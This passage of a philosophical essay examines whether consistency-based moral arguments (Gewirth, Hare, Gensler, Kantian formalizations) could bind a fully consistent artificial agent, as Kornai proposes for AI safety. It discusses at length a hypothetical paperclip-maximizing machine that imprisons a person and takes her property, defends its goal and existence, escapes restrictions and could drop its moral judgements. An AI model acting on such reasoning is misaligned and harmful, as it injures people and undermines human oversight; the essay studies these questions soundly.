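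The formal conclusion also differs from Gewirth's. He argued that every agent must *accept* that all agents have rights, whereas the formal conclusion is that all agents have them, with no reference to accepting or believing. It doesn't assign a duty to anyone in particular either. People can agree that "it ought to be that nobody interferes with Ruth", just as they can agree that "it ought to be that no child goes hungry", without agreeing about who must do what. Gewirth's principle is a rule for how each agent must act, so deriving it from the formal theorem would take a further step.

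Suppose that we index "ought" to an agent, so that O_Ruth φ means that φ ought to be from Ruth's point of view. The revised goodness axiom would then state that if something possible is good for Ruth in every context, it ought to be *from Ruth's point of view*. If we index the other axioms and the definition of a right in the same way, the proof still works and yields two results:

- O_Ruth (nobody interferes with Ruth's freedom and well-being)
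- O_Owen (nobody interferes with Owen's freedom and well-being)

But it no longer yields O_Owen (nobody interferes with Ruth's freedom and well-being). The counterexample is a model with four possible worlds. Ruth and Owen are both free in the first, only Ruth is free in the second, only Owen is free in the third, and neither is free in the fourth. Each person's "ought" requires only that person's own freedom. All the indexed axioms can be true in this model, even though Owen's "ought" does not require Ruth's freedom.

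One could get the missing result by adding the premise that whatever ought to be from one agent's point of view ought to be from every agent's. This is very close to the premise that Huckfeldt said Gewirth could not assume. Beyleveld might answer that an agent who understands what agency is has to accept it, but he would then have to derive it from more basic axioms about agency, which the existing formalization does not do.

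A fuller test would use a logic that distinguishes what ought to happen from what a particular agent ought to do. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre leave this to future work. They mention STIT ("seeing to it that"), a family of logics of agency, but warn that a version they tried needs infinite models, and Isabelle's model finders search only finite ones.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor. The repairs took only a few lines, but one of those lines is the goodness axiom, which contains most of what Gewirth's critics deny. The computer-checked version is valuable because it makes that premise explicit, so critics can point to the axiom they reject and defenders know what they have to justify.

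### Kant's universal law test for artificial agents

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) also formalized Kant's universal law test, adding it as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle. She then wrote down properties that philosophers expect of Kant's theory and had Isabelle search for proofs or counterexamples.

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) built a new logic for Kant's test of maxims. He wants AI systems to be able to judge whether actions are right or wrong without a list of forbidden acts. He uses the interpretation Korsgaard defends, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it.

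Olson writes a maxim as an action done for a purpose. In one of his examples, Karli falsely promises Jan that she will repay a loan, in order to get money to travel. The logic replaces the names with variables to produce a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise. Karli may act on her maxim only if she can will both it and this law without contradiction. Three rules produce the contradictions:

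- Nobody wills both something and its opposite.
- Whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- Whoever acts for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of achieving it.

Olson adds background facts. Two of them are that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If Karli wills the universal law, she wills a world in which false promises don't bring in money. But by acting on her maxim, she wills that her own false promise will bring in money. The test therefore forbids her to make the promise.

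The last background fact is too strong, since people still lend money even though some borrowers lie. It also makes the universal law unnecessary for deriving the contradiction. If a single false promise were enough to stop people from believing promises, Karli's own promise would defeat her purpose even if nobody else made one, so the example does not test what would happen if everyone acted on her maxim. Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional violations and that his logic needs ways to say "few" and "most".

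Universalizing the maxim matters more in Olson's second example, in which Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Her own maxim does not imply that anybody will murder her, but the universal law does, given that somebody else wants the job, and she cannot hold a job securely if she is dead. Olson contrasts this with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life. The cut may be the same as a murderer's, but the surgeon's method would still work if every surgeon used it, so the test permits it.

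In a third example, Karli wants more leisure, so she never helps anyone. Olson assumes that everybody wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without help from someone. If everyone followed her policy, Karli would be dead, yet she has to be alive to will anything. Her policy therefore fails the test, and it follows that she must help somebody. But the logic attaches every duty to a purpose, so the formal result is that she must help somebody *in order to have leisure*, a motive Kant would not have praised.

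These verdicts depend on assumptions as well as logic and facts. Kant's test is one of the rules, so the system does not show that an agent has to accept it. Another assumption is that a maxim is impermissible whenever the system cannot prove it permissible. A machine with gaps in its knowledge might therefore forbid harmless actions.

Olson also assumes that somebody has already described the maxim properly. He points out that the test may permit the murder if Karli describes it, accurately, as "destroying a collection of cells". Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, so his logic may reduce, but not remove, the moral judgement that people have to build into a machine.

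## Why an agent should care about being inconsistent

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, so that anyone who rejects its conclusion is inconsistent, a person who rejects it may not care. She can refuse to make the moral judgements that Hare and Gensler rely on. She can admit that she is contradicting herself and carry on. Or she can ask why she should be an agent, if agents have to accept moral principles.

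### Declining to make moral judgements

Victor, a car dealer, sells a car without telling the buyer that its brakes are failing. He would be furious if anyone did this to him. If he said that he ought to keep quiet, Hare could ask whether he prescribes the same silence when he is the buyer. But Victor is an amoralist who says only that he wants the money, and this doesn't commit him to any view about what sellers in general ought to do.

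Hare's argument doesn't work against such people, and Lebon reports in *Hare and Moral Thinking* that Hare still accepted this limit in 1981. Like the creditor, Victor can avoid moral words altogether or use them only to express indifference, as in "it is not the case that I ought to mention the brakes". This judgement contains no command, so it doesn't commit him to prescribing anything for the case in which he is the buyer. He can similarly escape Gensler's theorem by denying both that his silence is all right and that he ought to avoid it.

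Amoralism has a drawback. If Victor later buys a van from someone who has hidden the rust, he can sue her, shout at her or warn his friends, but he cannot sincerely say that she wronged him. Most people would find this position hard to maintain, but it is consistent. He might also invent a word that works like "ought" but applies only to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hare's view that people who alter the meanings of their words alter the questions they are asking. That is true, but it is no objection to Victor, because he was never trying to answer the moral question.

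Hare therefore offered amoralists a reason based on self-interest. As Lebon presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot work out how every act will affect their own interests, and would often get it wrong if they tried. So they have to rely on settled dispositions.
2. They cannot train themselves to be moral only when it pays. So they must choose between being generally moral and being generally selfish.
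3. Somebody bringing up a child purely for the child's own good would teach it to be moral, because crime rarely pays and people who don't love others are less successful at living happily among them.
4. So it is prudent to be moral.

Hare made an exception for an all-knowing, all-powerful "arch-demon", who could be moral only when it paid.

Lebon doubts the third line. A mother who cared only about her son's happiness would teach him to obey most laws and to be loyal to his friends and family, but probably not to risk his life for a stranger. If he became self-employed, she might not mind him understating his income, as long as others did the same and the tax office seldom caught them. Lebon admits that these are unverified empirical opinions, but so are Hare's.

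Lebon also points out that Hare only has to show that being moral is more prudent than being an amoralist, because Hare thinks logic has already ruled out every morality except utilitarianism. This doesn't make Hare's task much easier. If he is right about the logic, anyone who starts making moral judgements must become a utilitarian, and may have to sacrifice much of their own happiness for other people's. An amoralist who keeps his promises and is kind to his friends because it suits him gets most of the benefits of morality without those sacrifices.

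Even if Hare's argument worked, it would show that Victor is imprudent rather than inconsistent. Gewirth's argument is meant to apply to Victor directly, since he sold the car for a purpose.

### Accepting the contradiction

Suppose that Gewirth's argument is sound and that Ruth understands it. She sees that she contradicts herself if she denies Owen's right to his freedom, but she denies it anyway and locks him in his house.

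Robert Nozick thought that arguments like Gewirth's need a further premise, that the agent is committed to being consistent, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) explains. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick imagines a man who steals and kills. A philosopher shows him that something he accepts, X, commits him to behaving morally, so he must give up his immoral behaviour, X, or his consistency on this matter. The man replies that "if I had to make the choice, I would give up being consistent."

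Often he would not have to go that far, because he could give up X. Suppose a landlord thinks that landlords ought to repair broken heating within a day, but he has left his own tenants without heating for a week because he doesn't want to pay a plumber. This combination of belief and conduct violates Gensler's requirement of conscientiousness. He can comply by calling the plumber or by deciding that landlords have no such duty. Perhaps he grew up in an unheated house, thinks it did him good, and is willing for others to leave him without heating if he is ever a tenant. Then he doesn't violate the golden rule theorem either, so he is consistent even though his tenants still have no heating.

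Gewirth tries to prevent this by choosing an X that nobody can give up, namely being an agent. If he succeeds, Ruth has to respect Owen's freedom or put up with the contradiction.

People usually have practical reasons to avoid contradictions. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, and inconsistent plans cannot all succeed. The woman who wanted to catch the seven o'clock train but set no alarm will probably miss it. But Ruth's contradiction doesn't stop her from getting what she wants, since Owen stays locked in and she finishes her boat.

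It is also sometimes reasonable to live with a contradiction. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that most of us believe that some of our beliefs are false, while continuing to hold each of them. Someone who writes a field guide to birds may stand by every sentence in it and still be sure that it contains a mistake. Her position is inconsistent but sensible, because she doesn't know which sentence to give up. Ruth doesn't have this excuse, since she knows which of her claims causes the contradiction. But the example shows that Gewirth needs more than a general rule that people must never contradict themselves.

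Another critic, Bond, complained in 1980 that Gewirth would turn wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence" (reported in Kornai 2014, *Bounding the impact of AGI*). The complaint is easy to sympathise with, because nobody would resent Ruth for an equally bad mistake in calculating the tides, and Owen's grievance is certainly not that she is bad at logic.

Gewirth's defenders can answer that her act is wrong because it takes away a freedom to which Owen has a right, not because she contradicts herself. Her contradiction shows only that she cannot coherently deny that right. This is a good answer to Bond, but it makes Owen's right, rather than her own consistency, her main reason to let him out. If she is willing to contradict herself about his right, proving the contradiction again won't help.

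Kornai, a computer scientist who hopes to use Gewirth's argument to restrain advanced AI, readily accepts Bond's description. He argues that if wickedness is a form of incompetence, more competent agents will restrain less competent ones, as people already do to some extent. He acknowledges that the Third Reich and Cambodia are counterexamples. They are serious ones, because many of the officials who ran the Third Reich were highly educated and able to follow an argument.

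### Is there a reason to be rational?

Ruth might ask for a reason to stop contradicting herself. Kornai cites Nozick's observation that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational. Such reasons will not persuade someone who doesn't already respond to reasons of that kind.

Beyleveld argues in *Williams' False Dilemma* that agents must accept a general rule that they ought to act on whatever is dialectically necessary for them, because anyone who rejects this rule misunderstands what it is to be an agent. If he is right, Ruth makes a second mistake of the same kind when she denies that her first one matters, but if the first contradiction doesn't bother her, the second probably won't either.

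Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no reason to be rational as such. When we call the landlord irrational for leaving the heating broken, we are drawing his attention to something he already takes to be a reason to repair it, such as his tenants being cold. The criticism has force for him because of what he believes about his duty to his tenants, and consistency gives him no additional reason.

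Kolodny also criticised requirements in the "don't combine" form for treating both ways of removing the conflict, forming the intention and dropping the belief, as equally good. The landlord can sensibly reason from "I ought to repair the heating" to an intention to repair it, but not from "I don't intend to repair the heating" to "landlords have no duty to repair it". The criticism is fair when a landlord drops his belief only because plumbers are expensive. It doesn't apply when he has reconsidered what landlords owe their tenants and sincerely changed his mind.

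John Broome, who did much to develop the "don't combine" form under the name of wide scope, was more cautious. In 2007 he could find no satisfactory argument that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. He rejected the suggestion that they have one because rationality helps them achieve what they ought to achieve. If the murderous nephew is too disorganised to buy the arsenic, he is irrational, but his uncle is better off as a result.

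If Kolodny is right, Ruth's inconsistency alone gives her no reason to change her conduct. Anyone who uses Gensler's theorem would then have to give a reason to be consistent, because Gensler assumes there is one.

Nozick offered a different reason, which is that an immoral person has a less valuable life even if he neither notices nor cares, because "Not all penalties are felt." This relies on Nozick's theory that most value consists in bringing diverse things together into a unified whole, as a good painting does with its colours and forms. Philosophical Disquisitions finds the theory intriguing but thinly supported. The proposal does at least identify a way that immorality is bad for the immoral person other than involving him in a contradiction.

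### Asking why one should be an agent

Gewirth's argument resembles constitutivism, a family of views that derive norms from what makes someone an agent. In the best-known version, Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent rather than let the strongest desire take over, and that one can do this only by acting on principles one could will as universal laws. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, attributes much of the recent interest in constitutivism to Korsgaard and David Velleman.

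Enoch had attacked this approach in 2006. He imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim or commitment that constitutivists think every agent must have. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains the objection, which has these steps:

1. People who ignore the rules of chess are not playing chess. But the rules bind only those who have a reason to play, and the rules do not supply that reason.
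2. Suppose that people who reject a certain norm are likewise not agents.
3. Someone who rejects the norm can say that he is perfectly happy to be a shmagent, and ask why he should be an agent instead.
4. To answer him, constitutivists need to give him a reason to be an agent.
5. This reason cannot come from the norms of agency, because he is asking why he should follow them.
6. So those norms cannot be the ultimate source of what people ought to do.

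Ruth could similarly tell Gewirth that if only agents have to accept that Owen has a right to his freedom, she will stop calling herself an agent and go on building her boat.

Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess. A chess player can leave the board to consider whether to go on playing, but she is still an agent while she considers it, and she would also be an agent in any other game or practice she took up instead. Ferrero understands agency as the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, so even someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is exercising it. People can deliberately end their agency, but they do so as agents, for reasons. In *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, White makes a similar point in defense of Gewirth, arguing that even a plan to end one's agency requires some freedom and well-being to carry out.

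A shmagent who argues with constitutivists is therefore an agent. One who doesn't argue raises no objection, just as a parrot trained to recite the shmagent's lines raises none.

Enoch anticipated this reply. Perhaps nobody can stop playing the game of agency, but someone could play it under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess at gunpoint may move the pieces correctly without caring about checkmate. Ferrero answers that the prisoner is only pretending to play chess, in order to stay alive. But nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because people pretend for a purpose, and so pretending to act is still acting.

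Ferrero is persuasive about agency in this minimal sense, since Ruth cannot avoid having purposes and weighing reasons while she decides what to do. But he does not try to derive any particular norm from agency, and critics of the first half of Gewirth's argument deny that having purposes commits Ruth to claiming rights. If Gewirth defines an agent as someone who does claim rights, Ruth can build boats without being an agent. If he uses the minimal definition, she has to be an agent, but he still has to show that this commits her to claiming rights. Korsgaard faces the same choice of definitions, since a man who drifts from one desire to the next still seems to act for reasons in the ordinary sense.

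Even a norm that no agent can reject might lack authority. Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that arguments from the necessary conditions of thought show at most what people must believe, not that their beliefs are true. Ferrero accepts that constitutivism may have the same limit, and so may not prove the shmagent wrong. He thinks it is enough that nobody could rationally adopt the shmagent's position.

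Other defenders of constitutivism question whether it needs to supply a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. For example, a woman may have had no reason to become a mother and still have excellent reasons to feed her baby. Enoch could reply that those reasons come from the baby's needs, not from the definition of a mother. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also considers the objection overrated, but argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

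The dispute also affects Elstein's recent defence of Hare, which bases universalizability on the nature of agency instead of the meaning of "ought". He does this to stop a regress. If the reason given to someone for accepting a norm appeals to another norm, she can ask why she should accept that one too. Elstein, roughly following Korsgaard, thinks the regress ends only with a requirement that agents cannot avoid, which he identifies with Kant's universal law.

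This would close Victor's way out, but Elstein would then have the same problem as Gewirth. Elstein would have to show that the minimal kind of agency Victor cannot avoid includes universalizability in the sense Hare needs.

### Logical, normative and motivational force

An argument can have force for Ruth in three ways. It has logical force if she cannot accept its premises and deny its conclusion without contradicting herself. It has normative force if it gives her a reason to change her beliefs or conduct, whether or not she cares about that reason. It has motivational force if it moves her.

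The field guide's author feels only the logical kind, because her beliefs contradict one another but she has no reason to give up any particular sentence. Nozick's unfelt penalty would be a reason that does not move the person who has it. The parents in the Grimms' story changed how they treated the grandfather as soon as they saw their son carving a bowl, though nobody had given them an argument.

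Some of the objections to Gewirth are therefore weaker than they look. Nozick's immoral man is unmoved by the proof, but this doesn't show that he has no reason to change, and Gewirth never claimed that everyone who understood the proof would behave better. Enoch's objection is more serious because it concerns normative force. A shmagent can accept every step of the derivation and still ask why it gives him a reason to do anything. Hare tried to connect all three kinds of force by holding that people who sincerely accept a moral judgement act on it when they can, but weakness of will casts doubt on the account of "ought" behind this claim.

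Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Nozick may have underestimated how much people care about consistency, since people accused of wrongdoing often try to justify themselves instead of saying that they don't mind being inconsistent. This is probably true, but they may justify their behavior instead of improving it. For example, a landlord who wants to be consistent can persuade himself that a cold flat builds character instead of getting the heating fixed.

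## Whether the arguments bind a consistent artificial agent

Ruth can see that she is contradicting herself and lock Owen in anyway. A machine might be far more consistent. If it reasoned without mistakes and never tolerated a contradiction, a sound proof that every agent must respect other agents' rights might restrain the machine better than it would restrain a human. A few computer scientists hope to make advanced AI safe this way.

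### Kornai's proposal

Kornai first points out that we can sometimes know a machine will never do a particular thing, even if we don't know its goals or how it works. Suppose somebody builds a machine to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so the machine will fail however clever it is and however often it rewrites its own program.

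Kornai wants a proof of Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) that would bind every reasoning agent as firmly as a mathematical theorem does. His main example is Sylow's first theorem, which is about groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set, subject to a few rules. The hours on a clock face form a group under addition, in which nine plus five is two. According to the theorem, if a power of a prime number divides the size of a finite group, the group contains a subgroup, or group within it, of that size. Four is a power of two and divides twelve, so the hours must contain a subgroup of four, which is three, six, nine and twelve. No machine could build a group of twelve elements that lacked a subgroup of four.

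He thinks only a mathematical proof would be reliable enough. By his calculation, a machine able to wipe out humanity would have to make fewer than one error in 10⁶⁴ operations to be less dangerous than the natural causes of mass extinction, and no physical safety device is nearly that reliable. He also wants the proof to be short, because people make mistakes in long ones. Sylow's theorem is simple enough for many people to check, but Gewirth's own statement of his argument runs to 380 pages.

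A machine that obeyed the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) would have to leave people their freedom and well-being, but it would not have to share human tastes or work for human benefit. This guarantee would be modest, but people could rely on it without knowing what the machine was trying to achieve.

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Michael Bukatin and Zsolt Zombori present this as an alternative to training AI on human values. They object that people disagree about values, so the training has no agreed target. Some human values may also suit machines badly. The prohibition of murder, for example, matters less to beings that can be restored from a copy. Their main argument is that more capable machines are better at escaping restrictions imposed by others, but also better at reasoning. A machine whose good behaviour depended on its reasoning would therefore become safer as it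 became more capable.

### The difficulties Kornai names

Even if the proof were flawless, a machine could accept that all agents have rights and still not count humans as agents. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, who checked Gewirth's argument by computer without endorsing it, note that Kornai's proposal depends on machines recognising humans as agents. Kornai compares this to how people see a goldfish as an automaton whose well-being doesn't matter, as long as they believe the myth that it remembers only the last three seconds.

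He suggests building machines that can detect agents and that value this ability too highly to remove it. That might work, but the designers would be choosing a value for the machine, which he hoped to avoid. He would prefer to derive the ability from first principles but does not yet know how. Beyleveld and Pattinson argue from precaution that agents should treat anything that behaves like an agent as one. This might fill the gap, but only for a machine that already accepts the PGC.

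Another difficulty is that a machine might keep operating with a contradiction, as people do when they take another slice of cheesecake knowing they shouldn't. Kornai thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build machines free of internal conflict. He worries especially about self-deception, in which a system might run a process that its own list of processes doesn't show.

Gewirth's argument also begins with "I", and a loose coalition of machines might deny that it has a single "I". Suppose that one program orders scrap steel, another schedules a furnace and a third controls the locks on some doors. Together they might imprison Ruth and melt down her boat, although none of them has that purpose. Kornai observes that people already divide responsibility this way in firing squads. He holds that everyone who contributes to violating the PGC shares the blame, but accepts that limits on individuals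 do not automatically apply to a group.

Kornai relies on competition to deal with machines that refuse to be rational. He would like to prove that if a system of logic yields the PGC, any system that proves more must yield it too. He thinks machines that respected the PGC would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others. He calls these remarks speculative, and he has not proved the theorem. Even a proof would show only that every sufficiently powerful reasoner can *derive* the PGC. A machine could derive it, ignore it, and use the same powers of reasoning to compete with machines that obeyed it.

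### A consistent machine that wants paperclips

Suppose that a machine without any of these defects runs a workshop in Ruth's harbour. It is a single agent, it knows that Ruth is one too, and it puts up with no contradictions. More exactly:

- Its beliefs are true, and it believes whatever validly follows from them.
- Its preferences are complete, so that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
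- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The machine ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips there are, and more is always better. This ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Ruth's boat contains forty kilograms of steel fittings, enough for about forty thousand paperclips. The machine plans to lock her in her house and take the fittings, and it knows that nobody will stop it.

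Gensler's proof starts from the machine's act and moves, at line 3, to the judgement that the act is all right. The machine can reject this step, as an amoralist can, by denying that "all right" and "ought" apply to anything. But it can also accept the whole proof. When the roles are reversed, the machine is a boatbuilder, and Ruth is a machine that locks the boatbuilder in and turns its boat into paperclips. Because the original machine ranks outcomes by paperclips alone, whoever suffers, it sincerely consents to being treated this way. It can therefore take the fittings and still satisfy the golden rule theorem.

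Hare's argument applies only if the machine judges that it *ought* to take the fittings, and the machine can decline to make that judgement. If it does judge this, it must prescribe the same for the case in which it is Ruth, which it can readily do. Hare's best reply is then conditional reflection, the claim that fully knowing Ruth's wish to keep her boat would give the machine an equally strong wish about what should happen if it were Ruth. But the machine can know that it would want to keep the boat if it were Ruth and still prefer now that the boat become paperclips in that case as well.

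Hare would say the machine has not understood what it means for Ruth to be "I". But the machine could refer to itself by a serial number instead of "I" without losing any information. Its ranking is already consistent and covers every outcome, including those in which it is Ruth. To adopt Ruth's wish, it would have to care about something besides paperclips.

Gewirth's argument gets further, because the machine does act for a purpose.

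| Line of Gewirth's argument | What the machine can say |
|---|---|
| 1. I act for a purpose | Yes. It is collecting steel in order to make paperclips |
| 2. My purpose is good | Yes, in the thin sense that it ranks outcomes with more paperclips higher |
| 3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose | Broadly yes. It needs electricity, an intact memory and control of its own equipment |
| 4. So I must have them | Yes, if this means that its goal requires them |
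| 5. Other people ought not to interfere with them | No. It will try to prevent interference, but has no view about what other people ought to do |
| 6. I have a right to them | No |

The artificial agent can therefore stop at line 5, where Gewirth's human critics also stop. It has even less need than Ruth to go on, since it has no resentment to express in the language of rights.

### Wanting freedom and claiming a right to it

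The machine will defend its freedom vigorously. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals, meaning goals pursued for their own sake, will tend to want many of the same means. Whatever its final goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if the agent continues to exist and nobody changes what it wants. Kornai counts Gewirth's freedom and well-being among these generally useful means.

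But wanting something as a means is different from claiming a right to it. Suppose a storm and Owen are equally likely to cut off the machine's electricity for a day, and either would reduce its output by a thousand paperclips. The machine cares equally about preventing both, so it will spend as much on a lightning conductor as on a lock for the fuse box. If it had a right to its electricity, Owen would wrong it by cutting the power, but the storm would not. Nothing in its ranking of outcomes reflects this difference.

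The machine's interest in its own survival is also conditional. If Owen offered to replace it with a model that would make twice as many paperclips, it would help him switch it off. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself or change bodies, so an artificial agent may not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. This weakens line 3 as well. Ruth cannot sail to Norway unless she is free, but the machine could achieve its purpose through a successor even after permanently losing its own freedom.

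### What a theorem can rule out

Even if Gewirth's proof were flawless, Kornai's comparison with Sylow's theorem would be misleading. A machine that tries to build a group of twelve elements with no subgroup of four will fail, because Sylow's theorem shows that no such group exists. But a proof of the PGC would limit only what an agent can consistently think, so a machine that tries to take Ruth's fittings may well succeed.

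Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares moral truths to theorems. If there are objective moral truths, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AI would discover the same ones, just as they would agree about a correct proof. But she adds that recognising an obligation is very different from being compelled to fulfil it, since free agents can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics.

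A defender of Kornai could reply that a *fully* consistent machine would act on its obligations. Hare and Gensler hold that "I ought to leave Ruth her fittings" entails the command "leave them", so a machine that accepted the judgement and took the fittings would be inconsistent. If "ought" worked like this and Gewirth's proof were sound, a fully consistent machine that cared only about paperclips would be logically impossible.

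That would be a remarkable result, but it would do little to protect Ruth. A machine could still be consistent about steel, furnaces and locks, and inconsistent only in ignoring the PGC. That inconsistency would not reduce the number of paperclips it made, so the machine would have no reason of its own to remove it.

*Safety without alignment* comes close to conceding this in its discussion of what it calls Hume's problem. An AI system may have one part that learns to maximise some quantity and another that draws logical conclusions. Hume thought that reason is the slave of the passions, and the system's designers have to decide whether the deductive part will likewise serve the maximising part. Kornai and his colleagues do not think there is an easy answer. They propose to test different designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems, and they acknowledge that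 much of their proposal is still a research plan. If a design with the deductive part in charge turned out to be safe, its safety would depend on the designers' choice as well as on the proof.

### The orthogonality thesis

Kornai says that an error-free version of Gewirth's argument would defeat the orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow the argument. Bostrom, who named the thesis, holds that an agent could in principle combine almost any final goal with almost any degree of intelligence. If he is right, an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

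Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only that the combinations are possible, not that it would be easy to give a machine any goal one likes.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He separates this skill from rationality in a fuller sense with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning. Bostrom therefore thinks that the thesis could survive even if there were moral facts that moved everyone who fully understood them,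 because an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full understanding requires.

Kornai and Bostrom could therefore both be right. A sound version of Gewirth's argument would show that a paperclip machine is irrational in the fuller sense, while Bostrom's thesis is about what such a machine could do.

The philosopher David Chalmers contrasts Hume's view, that a system could have any values however intelligent and rational it is, with Kant's view, that a fully rational system would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, a rapid increase in machine intelligence would bring a rapid increase in machine morality. Chalmers notes that it would also be harder for humans to decide what later systems value, because those systems might reject their inherited values as irrational. He leans towards Hume but is not certain. Kant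 may also have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a highly intelligent system could lack. A 2015 essay from Oxford University Press adds that Kant's reasoning may apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, whereas a machine might be extremely good at getting results without having any.

Other critics argue that intelligence includes skill at moral reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a superintelligence should be able to see that making paperclips is not worthwhile, since it would surpass humans at every other kind of thinking. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that it could see this without caring about it. It might write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to act on them. It would also have a reason to keep its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

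Olle Häggström has described a way to close this gap. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which many specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards two of these assumptions: about 65% for objective moral truths and about 41% for the link between judgement and motivation.

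Dung replies that the link between moral judgement and motivation tells us which states of mind count as sincere moral judgements, not that intelligent beings will have them. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, people who believe in the link will say that its judgement was not sincere. Even if they are right, the machine would be just as dangerous. Dung grants that his opponents could still make their case by showing that nothing can acquire certain abilities without also acquiring certain goals. He doubts this because engineers can train systems to become very good at maximizing almost any score they choose, though he leaves open whether the same would hold for a system able to do nearly everything.

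*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends a connection of that kind. It rejects the orthogonality thesis as unrealistic because in living things knowledge and values evolved together and serve the same drive to survive and grow. This is good evidence about animals but weaker evidence about machines, which need not have evolved by natural selection. An agent could also have a drive to survive and grow without respecting others.

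*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues instead from the nature of action. It applies a test much like Kant's, which someone who lies merely for convenience would fail. Their reasoning is incoherent, so it can't explain their behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't count as action. The paperclip machine passes the test because its plan would work even better if everyone with its goal did the same. A machine that failed would be a shmagent, but it could still melt down a boat, even if this didn't count as an action.

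### Machines that make moral judgements

The arguments have more force against machines that are less single-minded. Suppose the machine in the harbour sincerely judges that it may take Ruth's fittings because it is more intelligent than she is. Hare's argument now applies, because the machine is making a moral judgement and giving a reason for it. The machine must accept that any more intelligent being may take what it needs from a less intelligent one. If a more intelligent machine wants to melt it down for its metal, it has to consent. It won't consent, because that would mean fewer paperclips, so it must give up its judgement.

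A paperclip-maximizing agent could instead judge that anyone may do whatever produces the most paperclips, which it can universalize consistently. Hare would then have to treat the agent as a fanatic. A machine with more varied concerns would find this escape harder. For instance, if it objected to being deceived by anyone for any purpose, it could not consistently think it all right to deceive Ruth in a similar situation.

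Gensler's requirements bind a machine more directly if its designers have trained it to value agreement between its judgements and its actions. The machine then has its own reason to remove an inconsistency, whereas Gensler otherwise has to assume one. But it can meet his requirements by changing either the judgement or the action. Suppose the machine judges that it ought to leave Ruth's boat alone and also wants the steel. If dropping the judgement satisfies its wish for agreement just as well, it will drop the judgement and keep the steel. The training helps Ruth only if the machine's moral judgements are harder to change than its plans.

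If Gewirth's argument were sound, a machine that values consistency could not reject the PGC without contradicting itself, and it would be motivated to act on it. But valuing consistency does not close the gap at line 5. It gives the machine a reason to act on what follows from its beliefs, and critics deny that other people's duties follow from them.

A machine able to rewrite itself might also remove its concern for morality. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who care about them would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because of what they would do afterwards. She thinks an artificial agent could refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason, provided that it really identified with its values and humans did not impose them by threats. The first condition is plausible, since the same reasoning leads the paperclip machine to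 protect its goal. This means that a concern for consistency or morality could last once a machine had it, but not that intelligence would produce that concern.

Several writers accept that someone has to build moral concern into an artificial agent. Olson gives artificial agents Kant's universal law as a moral axiom. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson want to program machines with principles of universalization and autonomy, a plan that McDonald examines critically. As the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* reports, Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu thinks AI systems could form maxims that take moral considerations into account without being moral agents. Because these proposals use consistency as a design for machines, they need a principle worth installing, but not a proof that every possible agent must accept it. *A theory of appropriateness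 with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) is sceptical that such a principle can be derived, because it denies that people build their varied moralities on a shared human core.

### A machine that has not settled its goals

The paperclip machine can resist all three arguments because it already knows exactly what its final goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a superintelligence would start with such exact knowledge. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips that are too small to hold paper or so flimsy that they would snap, or paperclips that nobody is left to use. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

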